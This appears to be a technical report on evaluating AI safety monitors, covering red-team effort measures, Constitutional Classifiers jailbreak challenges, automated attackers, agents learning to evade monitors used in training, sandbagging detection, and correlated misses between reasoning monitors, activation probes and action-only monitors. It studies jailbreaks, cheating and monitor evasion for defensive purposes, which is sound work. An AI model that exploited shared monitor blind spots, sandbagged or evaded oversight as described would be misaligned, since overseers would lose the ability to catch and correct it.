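The developer should report the effort attacks took along with their success rate. Suppose ten teams attack each monitor for up to 40 hours. Six defeat the reasoning monitor, after 3, 5, 9, 14, 22 and 31 hours, and six defeat the probe, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours. The success rate is 60% against both monitors, but the median time to defeat the reasoning monitor is 26.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for the probe, counting the four unsuccessful teams in each case as taking more than 40 hours. If fewer than half the teams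 had succeeded, the developer could report only that the median was more than 40 hours.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

The best-documented public red-team evaluations concern classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a written list of permitted and forbidden content to train language models to block such requests and answers. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a field. They offered up to $15,000 for one.

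The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions, with a central estimate of 4,720 hours from usage logs. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six. One report looked like a success until the researchers traced it to a fault in the software around the classifier. A developer should therefore test the complete system as it will run in deployment, not just the classifier.

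This prototype had a high rate of false refusals. A later version increased refusals in live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of unfamiliar attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype, and the evidence for the later version came from synthetic tests.

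In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration system to the public for a week. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge had different rules from the first test, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but that result would have been a poor guide to what the public could do.

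*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, in which a linear probe on the model's activations scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier. The system then blocks or allows those exchanges based on a weighted combination of the two scores. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. The researchers defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight.

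The researchers compared it with three earlier systems. The first follows the 2025 design, the second judges each answer together with the question, and the third adds a smaller classifier that screens traffic first.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
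| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because it depends on a single vulnerability. If the newest system were as vulnerable per attempt as the 2025 design, there would be about a 15% chance of a result at least this good. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which is generous, since testers build on what they have already tried. The systems protected different models, and the questions and payments changed partway through the series. The newest system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, which may have helped it block attacks.

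These results support using a probe together with a language model. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself only on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, where it let through roughly 1.4% of attacks and did almost as well as the larger of two language-model classifiers. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a probe, so a developer who wants to use a probe alone would need a new red-team evaluation. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, gives some reason for optimism. It found activation monitors more robust than text classifiers under adversarial pressure, whatever access the attacker had. That work also concerned harmful outputs.

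### Automated attackers and bug bounties

Human testing is slow, and Anthropic now automates much of it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Bug bounties pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal.

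The comparison covered eight bounty questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, making 24 combinations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026), the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

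In November Anthropic published details of Anvil, a system that runs many copies of its Claude model in parallel. In a separate test of extracting hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

Anvil may have had better access than the bounty participants did. 智东西 mentions that Anvil, unlike Anthropic's previous automated system, had a tool for checking the classifier's scores. If the participants had no such tool, some of Anvil's lead came from the test conditions.

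People also found attack strategies that Anvil didn't. Anthropic sampled both sets of attacks and sorted them into 54 strategies, of which 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample and 6 only in Anvil's. Anvil therefore covered 63% of the 48 human strategies. The strategies that only people used were weaker, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. But a developer who dropped human testing would still lose some coverage, as can happen when they replace a monitor with one that has a better average score.

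### From ten minutes to seven hours

Government testers have also measured safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. A success rate would not have shown this improvement, because the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

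The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as "between model generations". That makes it sound more general than it is, since the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended fields. The same team found that some other recent systems were broken by basic, widely available attacks, and that safeguards were often much weaker outside biology. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097), and that protection depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into it.

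### Reading a failed attack

When testers fail, the developer learns that a certain amount of effort was not enough, but not how much would be. By the 3/n rule used earlier for random samples, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours suggests, with 95% confidence, that finding one would take more than about 580 hours on average. This assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a success and that future attackers will have the same skill and tools as the testers.

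Neither assumption is safe. The only universal jailbreak against the second system in the table took 100 hours to find. A hundred people working 15 hours each might never find such an attack, despite spending 1,500 hours in total. The developer should therefore report the most hours spent by any one tester or team, as well as the total.

Better tools can quickly overturn a null result. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak against the system with two language-model stages, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Two expert teams spent more than 225 hours on two of Anthropic's newer models without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anvil then succeeded in all 24 combinations of task and model in a cybersecurity test, and its first successes took between half an hour and three and a half hours. The two results are compatible,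 because completing separate tasks is easier than finding one method that works on all of them, but the experts' failure did not mean that the models were secure.

The choice of attacker matters even with a similar budget. Anthropic's older automated system completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118. Anvil tends to do better when it runs on a stronger model, so this year's attacker may find something that last year's missed. Testers can also weaken an attacker by accident. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, those safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions.

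A developer can check for weak testers by giving them a version of the monitor with a known flaw. If the testers miss the flaw, their failure to evade the real monitor is only weak evidence that it is hard to evade. Testing also has to continue after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the two countries found vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers before and after deployment.

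### When the model itself is the attacker

Apart from a few on cyberattacks and hidden reasoning, these evaluations all concern people who want harmful information, whereas a reasoning monitor is often meant to catch misconduct by the model. A person seeking harmful information gains nothing unless it appears in the answer in some form, but an agent's misconduct may consist of one command that would be harmless in another task. A person can also try thousands of times and learn from each failure, while a deployed agent may get only one chance and remember nothing afterwards. Knowing that it took seven hours of expert effort to extract an answer therefore doesn't let us estimate how often an agent would get past the same kind of monitor.

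The closest evidence comes from tests of sandbagging. UK AISI compared probes trained to detect deception with monitors that used a model's outputs and reasoning text. With small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the text monitors got worse as the tasks got harder. With a larger model on a more complex task involving tools, both kinds of monitor were less accurate. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when the researchers trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they told it to do badly.

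In a red-team evaluation of misconduct, testers can write the agent's secret instructions, including instructions to evade the monitor. The agent itself must write the reasoning and commands, because scripted transcripts are a poor test of a probe. The developer also needs harmless runs with similar instructions, such as keeping a surprise party secret, to check that the probe isn't just reacting to the instructions rather than to misconduct.

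### Monitors used in training

A model can learn to avoid a monitor without intending to. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 training runs, the monitor flags 80 of them, and the developer penalises every flagged run. If training removes 72 of the 80 detectable cheats and none of the others, 28 remain and the monitor catches only 8. Cheating has fallen by 72%, but the monitor's detection rate has dropped from 80% to 29%. With more training, undetected cheating may become more common because it still earns the full reward. OpenAI saw this pattern in its 2025 experiments.

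This can make a comparison between monitors misleading. If the developer used the reasoning monitor in training but not the probe, the agent has practiced evading only the reasoning monitor. The probe will look better, as it did in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, but it could lose that advantage if the developer later trains the agent against the probe too.

For each version of the agent, the test record should therefore state whether either monitor affected the rewards, filtered the training data or helped to choose which version to keep. The choice of version is easy to overlook, but a developer who trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms may have chosen either the best-behaved version or the one the monitor is worst at catching. The record should also cover similar monitors, because an agent that has learned to evade one reasoning monitor may also evade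 another that reads the same text.

The fairest comparison uses a copy of the agent whose training involved neither monitor. The developer can train a second copy against the reasoning monitor and a third against the probe, then run both monitors on all three. These copies are only for testing, and they show how quickly each monitor stops catching misconduct when an agent is trained against it. If the probe fails after brief training, the developer will have to keep it out of training for as long as it is needed to catch misconduct.

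## Measuring whether the two monitors miss the same cases

A second monitor can catch an agent that gets past the first, but it helps less if the two miss the same cases. In the 400-case comparison, the reasoning monitor and the probe each missed 80 cases, including 32 that both missed. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had only about 16 in common.

### The miss correlation

If the monitors miss cases independently, with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss a given case is p₁p₂. Here that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so we would expect both to miss 16 of the 400 cases.

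The miss correlation, written φ (phi), measures how far the monitors depart from this. Give each monitor a variable that equals 1 when it misses a case and 0 when it catches one. The covariance of the two variables is P(both miss) − p₁p₂, and each has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

φ = (P(both miss) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

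Rearranging gives the joint-miss rate:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, φ is (0.08 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.25. With 400 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.36, so chance is unlikely to explain the correlation.

Comparing the reasoning monitor with itself helps show whether a φ of 0.25 is high. At the repeat rate used earlier, a second run would miss 24 of the 320 cases the first run caught. If it also caught 24 cases the first run missed, the two runs would share 56 misses, and φ would be 0.625. The probe therefore adds much more than a second run of the reasoning monitor would, but less than an independent monitor would.

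### When φ misleads

φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Two monitors can't both miss a case more often than the better one misses it, so when p₁ is the smaller rate,

largest φ = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

Suppose the reasoning monitor misses 20% of cases and a better probe misses 5%. The maximum possible φ is then only 0.46, which occurs when the reasoning monitor misses every case that the probe misses. A developer comparing several pairs should report each pair's maximum beside its measured φ, or readers could mistake a complete overlap for a moderate one.

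A pair with a lower φ can also have more joint misses. If a probe missed 45% of cases, independently of the reasoning monitor, φ would be 0, but 9% of cases would get past both monitors instead of 8%. The developer should choose the pair with fewer joint misses and use φ to understand why those misses occur.

φ also depends on the mix of cases. If the developer added 400 blatant cases that both monitors catch, φ would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, even though the number of joint misses would stay at 32. Combining categories can lower φ. The probe missed all 30 deception cases, but the reasoning monitor caught 24 of them, and those 24 disagreements make the monitors look more different. Without the deception cases, φ is 0.32, and both monitors miss 26 cases, compared with the 10 expected if their misses were independent. Within the deception category, φ is undefined because the probe missed every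 case, so its results don't vary.

Very good monitors are the hardest to assess. If two monitors each missed 1% of cases independently, both would miss one case in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the joint-miss rate was no higher than that, a developer would need about 30,000 misbehaviour cases with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures must be as rare as such software requires.

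### Estimating joint misses from the catches alone

On live traffic, the developer doesn't know how many cases both monitors missed, and reviewing unflagged transcripts to find out takes hundreds of hours. Capture–recapture seems to avoid this work. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

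For the monitors, the reasoning monitor's 320 catches are the marked fish. The probe also catches 320 cases, and 272 of them (85%) have marks. If the reasoning monitor caught 85% of the probe's cases, it presumably caught 85% of all cases, so the total is

320 × 320/272 ≈ 376

The real total is 400 and the two monitors caught 368 different cases between them, so both missed 32. The method estimates only about 8 joint misses because it assumes that the monitors catch cases independently. In fact, cases that the probe catches are also easier for the reasoning monitor, which caught 85% of them but only 80% of all cases. The error is just as serious in the earlier example with 120 cases of misbehaviour, where the method gives 80 × 75/60 = 100 cases and 5 joint misses instead of 25.

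The catches can't reveal the size of the error either, because φ depends on the number of joint misses, which is what the developer is trying to find. The same catches fit any of these totals:

| Cases that both monitors missed | Total cases | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 376 | 0 |
| 32 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 468 | 0.53 |

If the developer has good reason to think that φ is positive, the estimate of 376 is a lower limit. With a third monitor, the developer can estimate the correlation between each pair, but only by assuming that the link between two monitors is the same whether or not the third catches the case. To measure φ without such assumptions, the developer needs to plant cases or review a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

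### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions do fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written for a missile-defence problem. Every program ran on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

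The shared faults Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its results. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

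Testing could have the same effect on monitors. Suppose the developer uses each monitor's catches to correct the other, and eliminates half of the 48 misses unique to each. Both detection rates rise from 80% to 86%, but both monitors still miss the same 32 cases, and φ doubles to 0.50.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers could calculate φ for 158 pairs of programs from different agents. In 87 of those pairs φ was exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from using the wrong circle to enclose three points. Two reasoning monitors may therefore miss the same cases even if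 they use language models from different companies.

Combining programs still helped when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three of them, with average failures falling from 387 per million inputs to 131. That drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very poor program accounted for more than half of all failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173.

### How difficulty creates correlation

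Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two programs chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

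The first term is the probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance is positive and the programs fail together more often than that.

The totals in the 400-case example fit this model exactly. Suppose 200 cases are so easy that neither monitor ever misses them, and each monitor independently misses 40% of the other 200. Across all 400 cases, the miss rate averages 20% and has a variance of 0.04. The joint-miss rate is therefore 0.2² + 0.04 = 0.08, or 32 cases, even though the difficulty of the cases is the only link between the two monitors' misses.

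The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which the average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.0034% of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times higher, because the failures are concentrated on a few difficult inputs.

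*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs built by different methods, since the inputs that are difficult for one method may not be the ones that are difficult for another. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the reasoning monitor missed 40% of one half of the cases and none of the other half, and the probe did the reverse, each would still miss 20% overall, but they would never miss the same case.

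There is good reason to combine a reasoning monitor with a probe, since they use different evidence and needn't find the same cases difficult. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that a method chosen for being different may be so much less reliable that the pair does worse. The developer has to measure the particular pair, because the theory describes averages over many possible pairs.

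### Causes that the two monitors share

Some joint misses have a cause that the developer could remove. The table gives three possibilities and a way to check each.

| Shared cause | Why both monitors may miss a case | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The monitored model | The agent doesn't recognise that an action breaks a rule, so neither its reasoning nor its activations show any sign that it does | Run the same task with the rule stated clearly and compare the joint misses |
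| Labels from the old monitor | The probe learns to treat the reasoning monitor's misses as harmless | Train a second probe on labels from human reviewers |
| One team's idea of misbehaviour | The reasoning monitor's instructions and the probe's training examples leave out the same behaviour | Have a separate team define misbehaviour and collect cases |

Using the old monitor's verdicts to label the probe's training data is probably the easiest mistake to make, because it saves a lot of review time. If the old monitor catches 80% of misbehaving transcripts, one in five is labeled harmless in the training data. A second monitor would be most useful on these transcripts. The probe may still catch some of them, but training on these labels makes it more likely to repeat the old monitor's misses.

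A team's narrow idea of misbehaviour is harder to detect. If that team also builds the test set, the 400 cases won't include the behaviour it overlooks, so both monitors can miss that behaviour without affecting φ.

Before collecting any test cases, the developer can look for conditions that might cause both monitors to fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven conditions in which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several techniques, although they found notable variation. Their comparison was theoretical and did not cover monitoring, but the developer could make a similar list for two monitors and collect test cases for each condition that might defeat both.

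### Separating difficulty from shared causes

An explanation very different from general difficulty also fits the 400 cases. Suppose that 24 cases use a trick neither monitor can detect, and that each monitor independently catches 85% of the other 376. Both would then catch about 272 cases, each would catch about 48 alone, and both would miss about 32. The capture–recapture estimate of 376 would be the number of cases the monitors are able to catch.

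An agent could exploit a shared blind spot repeatedly, as it could a single monitor's misses. If the joint misses come from general difficulty instead, at least one monitor catches a difficult case 84% of the time. The developer can't tell from the table of catches and misses which explanation is right. A better test is to write several variants of each joint miss and run both monitors on them. Occasional catches suggest difficulty, while a group of related cases that neither monitor ever catches suggests a blind spot.

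Difficulty ratings can also help. The developer has reviewers rate each case before they know either monitor's verdict, then calculates the expected joint misses within each group. Suppose the results are:

| Rating | Cases | Missed by each monitor | Joint misses expected | Joint misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 200 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Subtle | 200 | 60 | 18 | 27 |
| **Total** | 400 | 80 | 20 | 32 |

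If the two monitors missed cases independently, the expected number of joint misses would be 16 without the ratings and 20 with them. The ratings therefore explain 4 of the 16 joint misses above the first estimate. The other 12 may have a shared cause, or the ratings may be too crude to capture how much the subtle cases differ in difficulty.

Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a blind spot that the two monitors share. If a language model produces the difficulty ratings, it may rate a case as difficult because it has the same blind spot as the reasoning monitor. Misses caused by that blind spot would then be attributed to difficulty. Ratings based on facts about the case, such as how many steps the misbehaviour took, reduce this risk.

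Changing one suspected cause of the shared misses gives stronger evidence than any statistical adjustment. Suppose the developer retrains the probe on human labels, and it still misses 80 of the 400 cases but shares only 22 of those misses with the reasoning monitor. φ then falls from 0.25 to about 0.09. The cases are the same, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. Chance still could, so the developer should retrain each version more than once. Without an experiment like this or a good independent measure of difficulty, the developer can report how many cases both monitors miss but not why.

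### Seven safeguards under automated attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed apply these ideas to safeguards that stop people from getting harmful answers from a language model. They distinguish three quantities that researchers often confuse. The right-hand column gives the equivalent of each for the two monitors.

| Quantity | What the researcher does | Equivalent for the two monitors |
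|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Attacks each safeguard separately and compares which harmful requests succeed | Testers try to evade each monitor separately |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Gives both safeguards the same inputs | Both monitors judge the same 400 cases |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks the whole system at once | Testers try to evade both monitors running together |

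The formula for joint misses applies only when both safeguards receive the same input. An attacker might use one prompt to get a harmful answer past the first safeguard and a different prompt to get the same answer past the second, even if each safeguard would block the prompt that got past the other. The two safeguards would then look equally vulnerable in separate tests but still work well together.

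The main experiment used 100 harmful requests, a small open model called Vicuna-7B and two families of automated attacks. The seven safeguards were two text filters, a language model that classifies requests and answers (the guard model), linear probes on a middle and an early layer, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that votes over altered copies of the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated each attack three times.

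They also repeated the attacks with no safeguard present. The first family succeeded on much the same requests each time, with an average φ of 0.620 between runs, which serves as the baseline. With safeguards in place, the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model had φ values from 0.488 to 0.646. No pair exceeded the baseline by more than 0.026, and the confidence intervals were typically about 0.34 wide, so the experiment couldn't distinguish any of these pairs from the baseline. Without that comparison, the φ values would look like evidence of serious shared weaknesses. The result doesn't show that the safeguards were independent, because with intervals that wide the test could have missed a moderate shared weakness.

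Much of the correlation arose because the model gave some harmful answers more readily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average φ of the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The share due to difficulty was 83% when calculated differently, from a fitted statistical model.

A developer comparing monitors shouldn't expect a similar reduction. In the 400-case test, the agent has already misbehaved in every case, so the difficulty of making it misbehave can't affect the result. The no-safeguard baseline is more useful in red-team evaluations, where testers attack each monitor separately.

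The percentage also varied within the study. It was 48% with the second family of attacks, where again no pair clearly exceeded the baseline, and 34% on Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily. Attacks on the unprotected Llama-2 succeeded only about 15% of the time, and the three baseline estimates for Llama-2 varied too widely (0.171 to 0.504) to support any comparison between pairs.

The guard model blocked almost everything, so there was little variation to correlate. Its low φ values with the other safeguards, between 0.014 and 0.110, therefore don't show that it had very different weaknesses. It allowed 3% of attacks from the first family but 19% from the second, which used about a thirtieth as many attempts, so a φ measured against one kind of attacker may not hold for another.

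On shared inputs, the early-layer probe and one of the text filters had a φ of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both therefore had the same results as the unprotected model, so the φ is not evidence that they work in similar ways.

### A good probe that blocked nothing

The middle-layer probe distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 ordinary harmful requests. It blocked none of the 300 prompts from the first family of attacks. This was a demanding test because the attacker could check prompts against the probe while searching, but the AUROC did not indicate that the probe would miss every prompt.

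The probe's threshold was also unreliable on harmless requests. The researchers set it to block 1% of a general collection, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the benchmark. The early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text (AUROC 0.866) better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones (0.643), so it was responding largely to topic. Both probes used the same model and training examples, and they had the highest φ of any pair (0.646), but this was too close to the baseline to show a shared cause.

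Combining safeguards gave less protection than the separate results implied. The six safeguards other than the guard model together allowed 57% of attacks, although only 47% had succeeded against all six in separate tests. The two probes together allowed 75%, no better than the 73% that the middle-layer probe allowed alone. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests, although only 60% had been refused in at least one separate test. Unlike monitors that only read a transcript, some of these safeguards change the prompt or the model's answer, which changes what the others receive.

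The study covers single requests to two small, older models, not misconduct by agents. Its baseline and its separation of the three quantities are more useful to a developer than its particular φ values.

### Errors in the labels

Mistakes in deciding which attacks succeeded can also change φ. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent each of thousands of grading requests to a language model twice, and the two verdicts differed in 4.7% of pairs, even at the setting meant to make the model's output repeatable. To reduce this noise, they had the grader judge each response five times and took the majority verdict. When they graded the same responses from one replicate twice this way, the two sets of majority verdicts had an average φ of 0.926, so no pair of safeguards could be shown to agree more closely than that.

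The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader found 167 of these harmful, so counting the refusals as failed attacks would have made the safeguards look better than they were. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample included 80 randomly chosen responses on which the grader's five judgements had been unanimous, and the researcher agreed with the grader on 63 of them. Using the human labels where they existed lowered the baseline to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

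The most damaging labelling error here is marking a harmless transcript as misbehaviour, because if both monitors correctly pass it, the developer counts a joint miss. Suppose that 20 of the 32 joint misses are really harmless. They make up only 5% of the 400 labels, but correcting them leaves 12 joint misses among 380 cases, when about 9 would be expected if the monitors missed cases independently, and φ falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Checking all 32 at ten minutes each would take a little over five hours, and the developer should do it before looking for any other explanation for the correlation.

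## What the replacement does to the remaining safeguards

A developer who replaces the reasoning monitor will usually keep other safeguards, such as an action-only monitor. The test should therefore compare how much misbehaviour gets past every safeguard, including the monitor, before and after the swap. Two monitors with the same detection rate can let very different amounts through, because one may mostly catch cases that the other safeguards would catch anyway.

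### Counting what gets past everything

Suppose the developer in the 400-case example also runs an action-only monitor that catches 280 of the cases (70%). The reasoning monitor and the probe both catch 272 cases, so those stay covered whichever of the two the developer keeps. The result depends on the other 128:

| Cases | Number | Action-only monitor catches | Action-only monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
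| Only the reasoning monitor catches | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Only the probe catches | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Neither catches | 32 | 8 | 24 |

The system misses 16 + 24 = 40 cases with the reasoning monitor, 36 + 24 = 60 with the probe in its place, and 24 with all three monitors. Although the reasoning monitor and the probe each detect 80% of cases alone, replacing the reasoning monitor with the probe lowers the whole system's detection rate from 90% to 85%, so 50% more cases go undetected.

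In this example, most of the cases that only the probe catches are already evident from the commands, while most of the cases that only the reasoning monitor catches involve innocent-looking commands. The reverse could just as well be true. A probe that missed 100 cases would be a better replacement than this one if the action-only monitor caught 70 of them, because only 30 would go undetected.

The statistical tests for comparing two monitors also work for comparing two systems. The new system misses 36 cases that the old one caught and catches 16 that it missed, a net loss of 5 percentage points with a one-sided 95% bound of 7.9. Because that bound exceeds the 5-point margin, the new system fails the non-inferiority test that the probe passed when the developer compared it with the reasoning monitor alone. The one-sided McNemar's test found no sign that the probe was worse than the reasoning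 monitor, but it gives a p-value of about 0.004 for the two systems (0.008 if two-sided).

These counts assume that the monitors don't affect one another. The developer should also test the assembled system, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combined safeguards let through more attacks than expected from testing each one separately.

### Yang's test of rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this kind of overlap on 1,119 written examples of actions that an agent might take, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 were labeled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang measured misses on the 560 labeled "block".

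Five safeguards judged each action. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. None of the five received the agent's reasoning or activations, so all were action-only monitors.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed more than either judge, 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

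Yang expresses such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent safeguards that would let through the same share of cases:

layers = ln(joint-miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two monitors is the square root of their product. Two independent monitors have a joint-miss rate of g², so they count as 2 layers. The two judges count as ln 0.052/ln 0.105, or about 1.3, and the rules with a judge count as about 2.1. For the reasoning monitor and the probe in the 400-case example, the joint-miss rate is 0.08 and g is 0.2, so

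layers = ln 0.08 / ln 0.2 ≈ 1.57

The lowest possible value, or floor, occurs when the better monitor's misses are all shared. The joint-miss rate then equals the lowest individual miss rate, so

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 when the miss rates are equal and higher when they differ, so a pair can score well above 1 without adding any protection. The 400 cases give these values:

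| Monitors | Cases that escape | Layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor and probe | 32 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning monitor and action-only monitor | 40 | 1.64 | 1.14 |
| Probe and action-only monitor | 60 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| All three | 24 | 1.91 | 1.09 |

The action-only monitor complements the reasoning monitor much better than it complements the probe. Even all three together are equivalent to slightly less than two independent layers. Like φ, this measure shows how much the monitors overlap but not how good they are, so the developer should report it alongside the number of escapes.

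Under Yang's stricter scoring, each pair of judges counted as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and each pairing of the rules with a judge counted as 1.86 to 2.09. Using a judge from a different company helped little. A DeepSeek model paired with each of the other judges counted as only 1.26 to 1.34 layers, though Yang tested it on just two of the three collections of actions.

### Low correlation is not proof of independence

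The median φ between the rules and the judges was close to zero, but Yang did not conclude that they were independent, because none of the four pairs passed an equivalence test after correction for multiple tests. The test used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses a case when the rules miss it with the odds when the rules catch it. A ratio of 1 means no association. To pass, a pair's plausible range had to lie between 0.5 and 2, limits that Yang had registered in advance. For three of the pairs, the range would have been too wide even if the estimate had been exactly 1.

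Yang had also registered a looser limit, a φ between −0.3 and 0.3. All four pairs met it, but so did a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. Under the registered plan, a limit was useless if clearly related judges could meet it, so Yang rejected this one. A developer could copy this check by running two versions of the same reasoning monitor through any test meant to show that a probe is independent.

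The study had no adaptive adversary and no activation monitor. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because their developers had used those two to tune or correct them. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in those two, compared with 53% in the third. On a set of risky commands from another research team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the misses of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

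The difference between the two kinds of pair held up when Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions, although individual miss rates changed considerably. Fixed versions were needed because, in the main test, a version Yang had not requested answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the field that records which model replied. A developer who uses a hosted language model as a monitor should save that field with every verdict.

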